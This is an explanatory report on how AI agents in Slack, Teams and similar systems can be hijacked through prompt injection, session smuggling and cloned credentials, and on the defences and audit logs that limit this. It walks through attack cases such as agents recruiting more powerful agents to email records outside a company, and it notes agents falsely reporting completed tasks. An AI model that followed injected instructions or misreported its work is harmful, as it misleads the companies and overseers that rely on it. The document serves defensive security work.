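A 2025 finding shows how an attacker can exploit a trusted connection between agents. ServiceNow sells software that companies use to manage IT requests and other internal work, and agents in its Now Assist product can find and call on one another. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni instructed a harmless-looking agent to recruit more powerful ones. Together, the agents created, read, changed and deleted records, and emailed the contents of some outside the company.

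Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that this "isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior" under certain default settings, so administrators have to change those settings. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* reports that AppOmni recommends supervising agents, disabling their ability to override supervision, and monitoring them. AppOmni, which sells a monitoring product, also suggests keeping agents' duties separate.

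The other finding is an attack over A2A that Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls agent session smuggling. Two agents exchange ordinary messages in a session, and one hides instructions among its replies. A2A lets agents remember recent exchanges, so the attacker can build up to the harmful request over several messages. *When AI Agents Go Rogue* (Underhill, 2025) reported the attack in November 2025.

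Suppose a supplier's agent contacts Triage over A2A about a late delivery. Its certificate is valid, and its first ten messages are about dates and tracking numbers. In the eleventh, it asks Triage to have the supplier's bank details updated "as agreed". The agent that passed the certificate check is the attacker, so checking again wouldn't help.

### One credential and many copies

Even if nobody has manipulated Triage, its name may not identify which program sent a message. At the end of the month, the company might run ten copies of Triage to clear a backlog, all with the same identifier and Slack account. If one copy reads Omar's invoice and starts making bad requests, the messages Ledger receives show only the name "Triage", so the company would have to stop all ten copies to be safe.

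Otsuka and colleagues point out that anyone with an agent's software and credential can run hundreds of copies at once, each of which looks genuine. They distinguish the model, the agent as a company has configured it, the running process, and the authority that someone has delegated to it. If each running process had its own credential, Ledger could reject requests from one copy and keep working with the other nine. The company would have to issue and revoke more credentials and record which process each one belongs to.

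Otsuka and colleagues cite an industry survey in which 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treated agents as separate identities. Special hardware can make a credential harder to copy by tying it to one protected environment, but Otsuka and colleagues warn that someone could replicate that environment on other machines.

Agreement between agents is also weaker evidence when they are copies of one model. Suppose Ledger changes bank details only if three agents have reviewed the invoice, and each agent misses a forgery 10% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, all three would miss it 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). If they are copies of one model reading the same PDF, they may all make the same mistake, and all three could miss it close to 10% of the time.

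Using three different models would help, but perhaps less than a company expects. In the prompt injection competition, attacks that worked on the most robust models also worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time.

Wang, Chen and Gong (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, studied how a manager agent should combine answers when an attacker controls some of the agents in a group. Some attacks succeeded every time against existing methods. The researchers' method chooses the answer closest in meaning to a large enough share of the others, and it withstood every attack they tried. It relies on most of the agents being honest, so an attacker who ran three of five agents could give a false answer the most support. Ledger would therefore need to know who operates each agent and which copies share a model before it counted their votes.

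### Limiting what Triage may ask for

Ledger's harness can accept that a message came from Triage and still refuse the request. The company might let Triage request payment of an approved invoice to the account already on file, and nothing else. Omar's plan would then fail at step 4, because Triage wouldn't be allowed to ask for new bank details.

Permissions should also shrink as a task passes from one party to the next. With S for the set of actions each party may take on the task:

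S(Ledger) ⊆ S(Triage) ⊆ S(Dana)

Dana can approve any payment up to £20,000. Triage receives permission to arrange one payment of £18,400, and Ledger uses only that permission to make it, even if Ledger's own account can do more. Otsuka and colleagues call this scope attenuation and say it is hard to enforce between organisations because services don't share a vocabulary for comparing permissions. Within one company, the harness can compare permissions using the company's own list. Otsuka and colleagues also describe MAPL, a policy language that can restrict the order of an agent's actions. The company could use it, for example, to forbid a payment within a day of a change to the account number.

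A shorter list of tools may also affect the model's behaviour. *Same Payload, Different Channel* (2026) compared models with and without tools available when the user's message contained a malicious instruction. Making tools available raised compliance with the instruction from 24% to 53% in models designed for agent work, and from 54% to 78% in general models. This suggests that while Ledger's harness handles Triage's requests, it should hide the tool for editing supplier records from the model as well as block its use. The experiment didn't test messages from agents, so the benefit might be smaller for them.

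Narrow permissions are less of a hindrance when the work is predictable. If the company pays 200 invoices a month and four suppliers change banks, staff would have to handle those four changes themselves. But if Dana asked the agents to "sort out the problem with this supplier", nobody could list every necessary permission in advance, so a narrow grant would keep stopping the agents partway through. The ServiceNow remedy has a similar drawback, because agents with separate duties can't turn to one another when they unexpectedly need help.

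Narrow permissions also don't prevent misuse of the actions an agent is still allowed to take. Triage's normal job includes marking deliveries as received, so Omar's hidden text could cause it to mark a missing delivery as received.

### Asking Dana outside the channel

The harness could ask the company's login service to send a confirmation prompt to Dana's phone, using a standard called CIBA that Otsuka and colleagues describe. Neither Omar nor Triage can answer that prompt by writing in Slack.

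Dana still needs the right information. If her phone shows only "Pay invoice 2087, £18,400?", she will say yes, because she does want to pay it. The prompt should also show the destination account and state that it has just changed. The payment system should supply those details, since a summary from Triage could repeat Omar's story. The approval lookup matters too, because one type of attack in the tests by Zhao and colleagues used an invented chain of approvals to make a harmful action look authorised.

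Otsuka and colleagues doubt that human approval can keep up with agents that act all day without supervision. Zhao and colleagues tested a defence that asks a person only about suspicious actions. It filtered the text that the model read, then checked each tool call and allowed it, blocked it or sent it to a person. With GPT-5.3-Codex, it stopped every harmful action in their benchmark and interrupted about nine of 899 tool calls (1%) on ordinary tasks.

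If each interruption took Dana half a minute, nine would take less than five minutes, while approving all 899 would take about seven and a half hours. The result is encouraging, but the researchers designed the defence for their own benchmark and warn against treating it as general protection. The count also leaves out waiting time. If Dana were on a flight, a single prompt could delay a payment for hours.

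### Tracking where an instruction came from

Ledger could make a better decision if the new account number came with its source, a PDF Omar had posted. Triage's harness could attach a source to each piece of information and keep it attached as the information moved between agents. Ledger's harness could then apply a simple rule, such as accepting account numbers only from the supplier records.

This works best for values that an agent copies exactly. An instruction is harder to trace because a model can rewrite it or be influenced by it without repeating any of its words. The cautious solution is to mark everything Triage writes after reading the PDF as possibly influenced by Omar. But Triage reads outside documents all day, so almost everything it writes would be marked in this way. Ledger would then either reject most of Triage's work or send most of it to Dana.

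Researchers are working on more precise methods. Liu and colleagues mention NeuroTaint, which follows information through an agent even when its wording changes, and ARGUS, which builds a graph of what influenced an action. Another system, ChainCaps, reduces an agent's permissions as the output of one tool feeds into the next. A company could also have a model without tools copy the invoice number, amount and supplier name into fixed fields, and pass only those fields to Ledger. That would keep Omar's hidden sentence from reaching Ledger, but it would also remove an honest supplier's request to delay half the payment until the rest of the order arrived.

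The constitution in Case Study 10 shows why the source label has to include more than the original author. Ash had helped write the document and saved the link, but the harmful text arrived later, so a useful label would also have recorded that Negev could still edit the page. Existing connections often lose much simpler information. Otsuka and colleagues note that in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, a tool call carries no checkable link to the consent that justified it.

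### Treating agents' messages as information

Ledger's instructions could tell it to treat messages from other agents as information, never as commands. Liu and colleagues tested something close to this by replacing the statement that the planner had approved the task with a one-sentence instruction to evaluate it independently. Compliance with harmful tasks fell from 60% to 13% for GPT-4o-mini and from 60% to 23% for DeepSeek-Chat. Even with a similarly large drop, Ledger would still carry out a substantial share of harmful requests.

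A model can also follow a later instruction instead of a written rule. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open-weight models conflicting instructions, such as two different places to save a file. When an operator's rule at the start of the conversation conflicted with a later instruction, every Qwen model usually followed the later one. OpenAI's gpt-oss models usually followed the rule when they followed either instruction. Models mentioned the conflict or hedged in at most 3% of the replies that followed one of the two instructions, so Ledger might ignore its rule without anyone noticing. The conflicts were harmless and the models weren't the strongest available, so the results don't show how often a leading model would obey an attacker.

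Liu and colleagues report no results for the sceptical prompt on harmless tasks, so it may also have made the models refuse legitimate work.

The harness can enforce the rule more reliably by making only payments that match Dana's approval, including the bank account. Triage can then flag a payment to Ledger but can't authorise one.

Applied strictly, this would require Dana to approve each of the week's small invoices herself instead of delegating them. She could instead record a standing approval that lets Triage choose payments to existing accounts, up to £500 each and £2,000 a week in total. If someone manipulated Triage, it could still pay the wrong suppliers, but the company would lose at most £2,000 a week through that approval. A higher limit would save Dana more time but put more money at risk.

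## Can people tell afterwards who did what?

Suppose the £18,400 for invoice 2087 went to the wrong bank account, and a week later the company asks an investigator to find out why. The investigator needs to establish:

- who asked for the payment, and in which message;
- which agent made it, and which running copy of that agent;
- whose authority the agent used;
- who approved the payment, if anyone, and what details they saw;
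- what the payment system did, including which account it paid.

How much of this the payment system's log contains depends on how Ledger connected to it. The same payment could produce any of these lines:

```
10:02:14  user=dana              pay invoice 2087  £18,400
10:02:14  user=svc-ledger        pay invoice 2087  £18,400
10:02:14  agent=ledger for=dana  pay invoice 2087  £18,400
```

| What the investigator needs | Ledger acts as Dana | Ledger uses a service account | The log names Ledger and Dana |
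|---|---|---|---|
| Requester | Appears to be Dana, even if Omar asked | Missing | Dana appears as principal, but Triage is missing if it passed on the request |
| Agent | Missing | Present, if Ledger has its own account | Present |
| Running copy | Missing | Missing, unless each copy has its own credential | Missing, unless each copy has its own credential |
| Authority used | Dana's | The service account's | Dana's, through Ledger |
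| Approval | Only in a separate record | Only in a separate record | Only in a separate record |
| Action | Present | Present | Present |

The log is most misleading when Ledger acts as Dana, because an investigator who finds her name may stop looking and blame her. If the log shows a service account instead, the investigator knows that somebody's name is missing.

Ledger's harness can fill most of these gaps. If it copied the message's channel ID and timestamp into the payment's reference field, the investigator could go straight from the payment to the request.

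Girouard wants each log entry to name the agent, the user it acted for, the resource and the access it used. Keycard's log also records who responds to an approval request, so it names the colleague who was refused permission to approve a deletion. The agent in that case ran on a framework called eve, whose own approval step accepted a response from anyone in the channel. If anyone can respond, an entry that reads only "approved" would be weak evidence that someone with authority approved the action.

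### Tracing one Teams message through three logs

Microsoft's logs can identify an agent, but an investigator may have to combine several of them. Graeber, in *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, published the records from a test he ran in May 2026 for the security company Red Canary. He used an agent's user account, named Mr. Roboto, to post a suspicious link in a Teams channel. Teams showed people that the sender was an agent, but its log entry looked like an ordinary user's. He traced the message as follows:

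1. The Teams log gave the account, the channel, the time, the link and the ID of the token that the sender had used. It also gave a network address, but the address belonged to Microsoft.
2. The same token ID led to an entry in the Microsoft Graph activity log. This had the sender's real network address and showed that the message came from a PowerShell script.
3. The token ID also led to a sign-in record, which identified the account as an agent's and gave the agent identity and blueprint behind it.

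Without the sign-in record, the logs contained no clear sign that Mr. Roboto wasn't a person.

A token ID doesn't always identify a single action. Entra had issued this token about half an hour before the message, and if the agent had used it to post 50 messages, all 50 would have had the same token ID. The investigator would then have had to match them by time.

None of these records would show who in a channel had asked an agent to act. Nobody had asked in Graeber's test, because his script sent the message directly. Microsoft says its unified audit log captures prompts and responses for AI apps, which could help if the log covers the agent.

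The records are better when an agent acts on behalf of a user. In another test, Graeber had an agent send an email on his behalf. The mail log recorded the agent, its blueprint and his account in one entry. The entry also contained a request ID that matched the Graph log, so he could find the exact request without relying on timestamps.

A separate log showed that, about 20 minutes earlier, he had given the agent's blueprint permission to act for him. Those records prove that he delegated authority, but not that he asked for that particular email. Dana's general permission for Ledger to use her access likewise wouldn't prove that she asked for a specific action.

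Graeber found no field that directly states which arrangement an agent used, so he reproduced each one and compared the sign-in records.

| How the agent acts | Sign-in log | Value that distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Under its own identity | Service principals (accounts for software) | `agentType` is `agenticAppInstance` |
| Through its own user account | Non-interactive users | `agentSubjectType` is `agentIDuser` |
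| On behalf of a person | Non-interactive users | `agentSubjectType` is `notAgentic` |

When an agent uses a person's access, the value `notAgentic` in the subject field describes the person, and `agentType` still marks the program as an agent. A search that treated `notAgentic` as proof of human activity would miss everything agents did on behalf of people.

### Which Microsoft logs mark agents?

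Microsoft's FAQ on Agent ID says that Entra's audit logs, which record changes such as new accounts, don't distinguish agents by default. But another Microsoft page describes an `agentType` field in those logs that does, and a Microsoft copy of that page still included the field in September 2026. The FAQ therefore seems out of date on this point.

When a company collects the logs with its own software, Microsoft returns the field value that marks an agent's user account only if the software adds a particular header to its request.

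The FAQ also says that Graph activity logs record an agent's user account as a user, and it advises companies to match the entries with sign-in logs. Graeber's records show the same labeling. His Graph entry contained the agent identity's ID, but nothing that marked the ID as belonging to an agent.

A company also has to set up Graph activity logs in advance. According to Microsoft, they require a paid Entra licence, an administrator to configure them and somewhere to send the data. If the company hadn't done this before the payment, the investigator would probably have to work without them.

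### What Slack and Claude Tag keep

Slack's audit log covers code channels mostly at the channel level. It records when someone creates or archives a code channel, when the membership changes, and when administrators install an app or change its scopes. It has no separate entry for when an agent posts a code change or updates the information at the top of the channel, though people can see the results in the channel.

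The messages are therefore an important part of the record. They remain searchable after an agent archives the channel, and companies can export them or place them under a legal hold. Without a hold, Slack keeps them for as long as the company's retention policy allows. If that policy deletes messages after 90 days, an investigator who starts on day 100 may have an audit entry for the channel but no copy of the request. Slack offers audit logs only on Enterprise subscriptions.

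Slack's records also don't cover what an agent does outside Slack. If an agent reads a message in Slack and then changes a record in another system, the investigator needs logs from the agent's provider or from that system.

Anthropic states that Claude Tag has "no per-action log of every task and who asked". An investigator has to combine the Slack thread, the connected service's records and, on the Enterprise plan, the session transcript. Commits and pull requests link back to the thread that led to them, but in most other services an action appears only under the service account. If Claude Tag had paid invoice 2087, the payment system would show only the service account, and the investigator would have to use the payment time or invoice number to find the thread.

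If Dana had let Claude use her personal connector for the payment system, the work would appear under her name, according to Anthropic. The system's log might not show whether Claude or Dana made the payment.

Claude Tag's export of network requests also can't show for certain who did what. Anthropic calls it "best effort" and says a missing entry doesn't prove that Claude made no request.

Session transcripts contain more detail, including what people wrote, which tools Claude called and what came back. But Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* describes several gaps:

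- The field for the person who started a channel session can be empty. So can the field for who sent a particular message, if Anthropic can't attribute it.
- The agent owns the session when someone mentions Claude in a channel. A search for sessions by Dana's user ID leaves out those sessions, even if she started them.
- Transcripts omit the model's reasoning, and long tool results are cut short unless the investigator asks for more.
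- If someone deletes the channel in Slack, Anthropic deletes the transcripts too.

The last of these could matter in a fraud case, because anyone who could delete #supplier-payments could remove both the conversation and the transcript. Anthropic also lets a company's Owners set sessions to be deleted automatically after as little as 30 days of inactivity. A company that uses agents for payments should regularly export these records and store them where neither the agents nor the channel's members can change them.

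An agent's own summary is poor evidence of what it did. In the Discord study, Shapira and colleagues found that agents sometimes reported completing a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. If Ledger posts "Paid invoice 2087 to the usual account", the investigator should still check which account received the money.

### Labels in the channel

People in the channel need to know who is acting before anything goes wrong. Slack's *Agent design* says they should never have to wonder whether they are dealing with a person or an automated system. It recommends naming an agent after its job, as in "Deal Desk", and giving it a picture that clearly doesn't show a person. If the agent acts for someone, it should add "on behalf of" and that person's name. The agent should also label content that nobody has reviewed.

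Slack displays an "App" label beside an app's name, but the developer has to add most of the other information. For example, Slack suggests that developers include a line of small text saying that a model wrote the message, but an agent can leave it out. When an assistant posts through Dana's account with a user token, that line may be Omar's only sign that Dana didn't write the message.

Teams also has more than one kind of label. Graeber's test message had a label showing that its sender was an agent. Microsoft explains that developers can also add an "AI generated" badge to a message with a line of code. A message without the badge may therefore still be AI-generated. If an employee pastes in a chatbot's answer, it wouldn't get an agent label, because that label describes the account that sent the message.

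Microsoft announced in *MC1251206* (2026) that Teams would detect and label external meeting assistants, and that organisers could admit, refuse or remove them. It planned to finish rolling this out by October 2026.

Apparently no published study has tested whether people notice these labels in a busy Slack or Teams channel, or what they think the labels mean. A useful study would show employees a mix of posts from Dana, her assistant and Ledger, then ask who wrote each one and who authorised it. Someone could recognise Ledger as software and still assume that its message "Payment cleared" meant Dana had approved the payment.

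### What EU law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people are clearly informed, no later than their first interaction, that they are dealing with AI. There are exceptions for cases where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and careful person in that situation, and for some systems used in law enforcement.

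This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. In 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying parts of the Act, but within Article 50 it proposed extra time only for providers' separate duty to mark generated content in a way that software can detect.

A company that builds an agent for its own staff can count as the provider, and the Act can cover a British company if its staff in the EU use the agent. A program called Ledger with an "App" label might be obvious enough to pass the Act's test. An assistant that writes to Omar through Dana's account would be much less likely to pass, because everything Omar can see suggests that he is talking to Dana.

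Article 50 doesn't require the agent to say whose permissions it has or whether anyone approved its request, so a message could comply with the disclosure duty and still leave Omar unsure whether to act on it.

### Should an agent have a place in the organisation chart?

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has argued that companies should treat agents more like employees and give them identities (Okemwa, 2026, *You need to give them identities*). Microsoft had described such a product in November 2025, in a notice to administrators that called the agents "virtual colleagues" and gave them places in the organisation chart (Microsoft, 2025, *MC1183300*). Microsoft withdrew the notice within a week, according to *Microsoft’s Agent 365 digital ’employees’ are coming for your business* (Foley, 2025). A year later, *Agent Governance Is a Team Sport* (Heil, 2026) described a place in the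 chart as a feature of supported agents built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents.

If Ledger makes a mistake, Omar can check its directory entry to see who is responsible for it, without searching through Slack's app settings. *Here's what the AI-native org chart could look like* (Stoller, 2026) describes charts that could also track access to systems and spending authority. Ledger's entry might record that it pays invoices Dana has approved but can't approve payments or change bank details.

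The chart has to show the right person, though. Microsoft's 2025 notice placed an agent under its sponsor, but Microsoft's setup instructions place it under its creator. If Omar had set up Ledger, employees might see him, a contractor, as its supervisor, although Dana answered for its work.

A job title can also suggest authority that the agent doesn't have. A trainee who saw "Ledger, Payments Manager" above them in the org chart might follow its instructions as they would a manager's. National Law Review's *AI Agents In the Workplace* warns that giving agents human names, titles and places in the chart can make it harder to tell a tool from a human decision-maker. It says the employee who deployed an agent for a task remains responsible, even if the agent appears above that employee in the chart.

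The same article raises a legal problem with agents that use a company email address and signature. If an agent promised an employee leave, the company might have to consider whether the promise was binding, as a human representative's could be. A similar question could arise if Ledger told a supplier that the company accepted a higher price.

Most of the practical benefits come from the directory entry, which can name the person responsible for the agent and list its limits without making it seem human. A name like Ledger is enough for people to mention the agent in a channel. A human face might make some employees more comfortable using it, but wouldn't help them understand what it is allowed to do. Companies therefore have good reason to list agents in the directory, preferably in a separate category from staff, and little reason to give them human names or portraits.

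On 3 December 2026 Microsoft demonstrated a Teams agent that joins meetings with a realistic face and a synthetic voice, according to TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft Teams, l’avatar IA che potrebbe sostituire i manager*. The agent can also appear as a particular executive's "digital twin", with that person's face.

Article 50 separately requires a company that uses AI to create a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial, which could cover a convincing twin. But if Dana's twin told a meeting to pay a supplier, Omar couldn't tell from an "AI" label whether she had authorised it to approve payments. He would still need to find her approval in the payment system.
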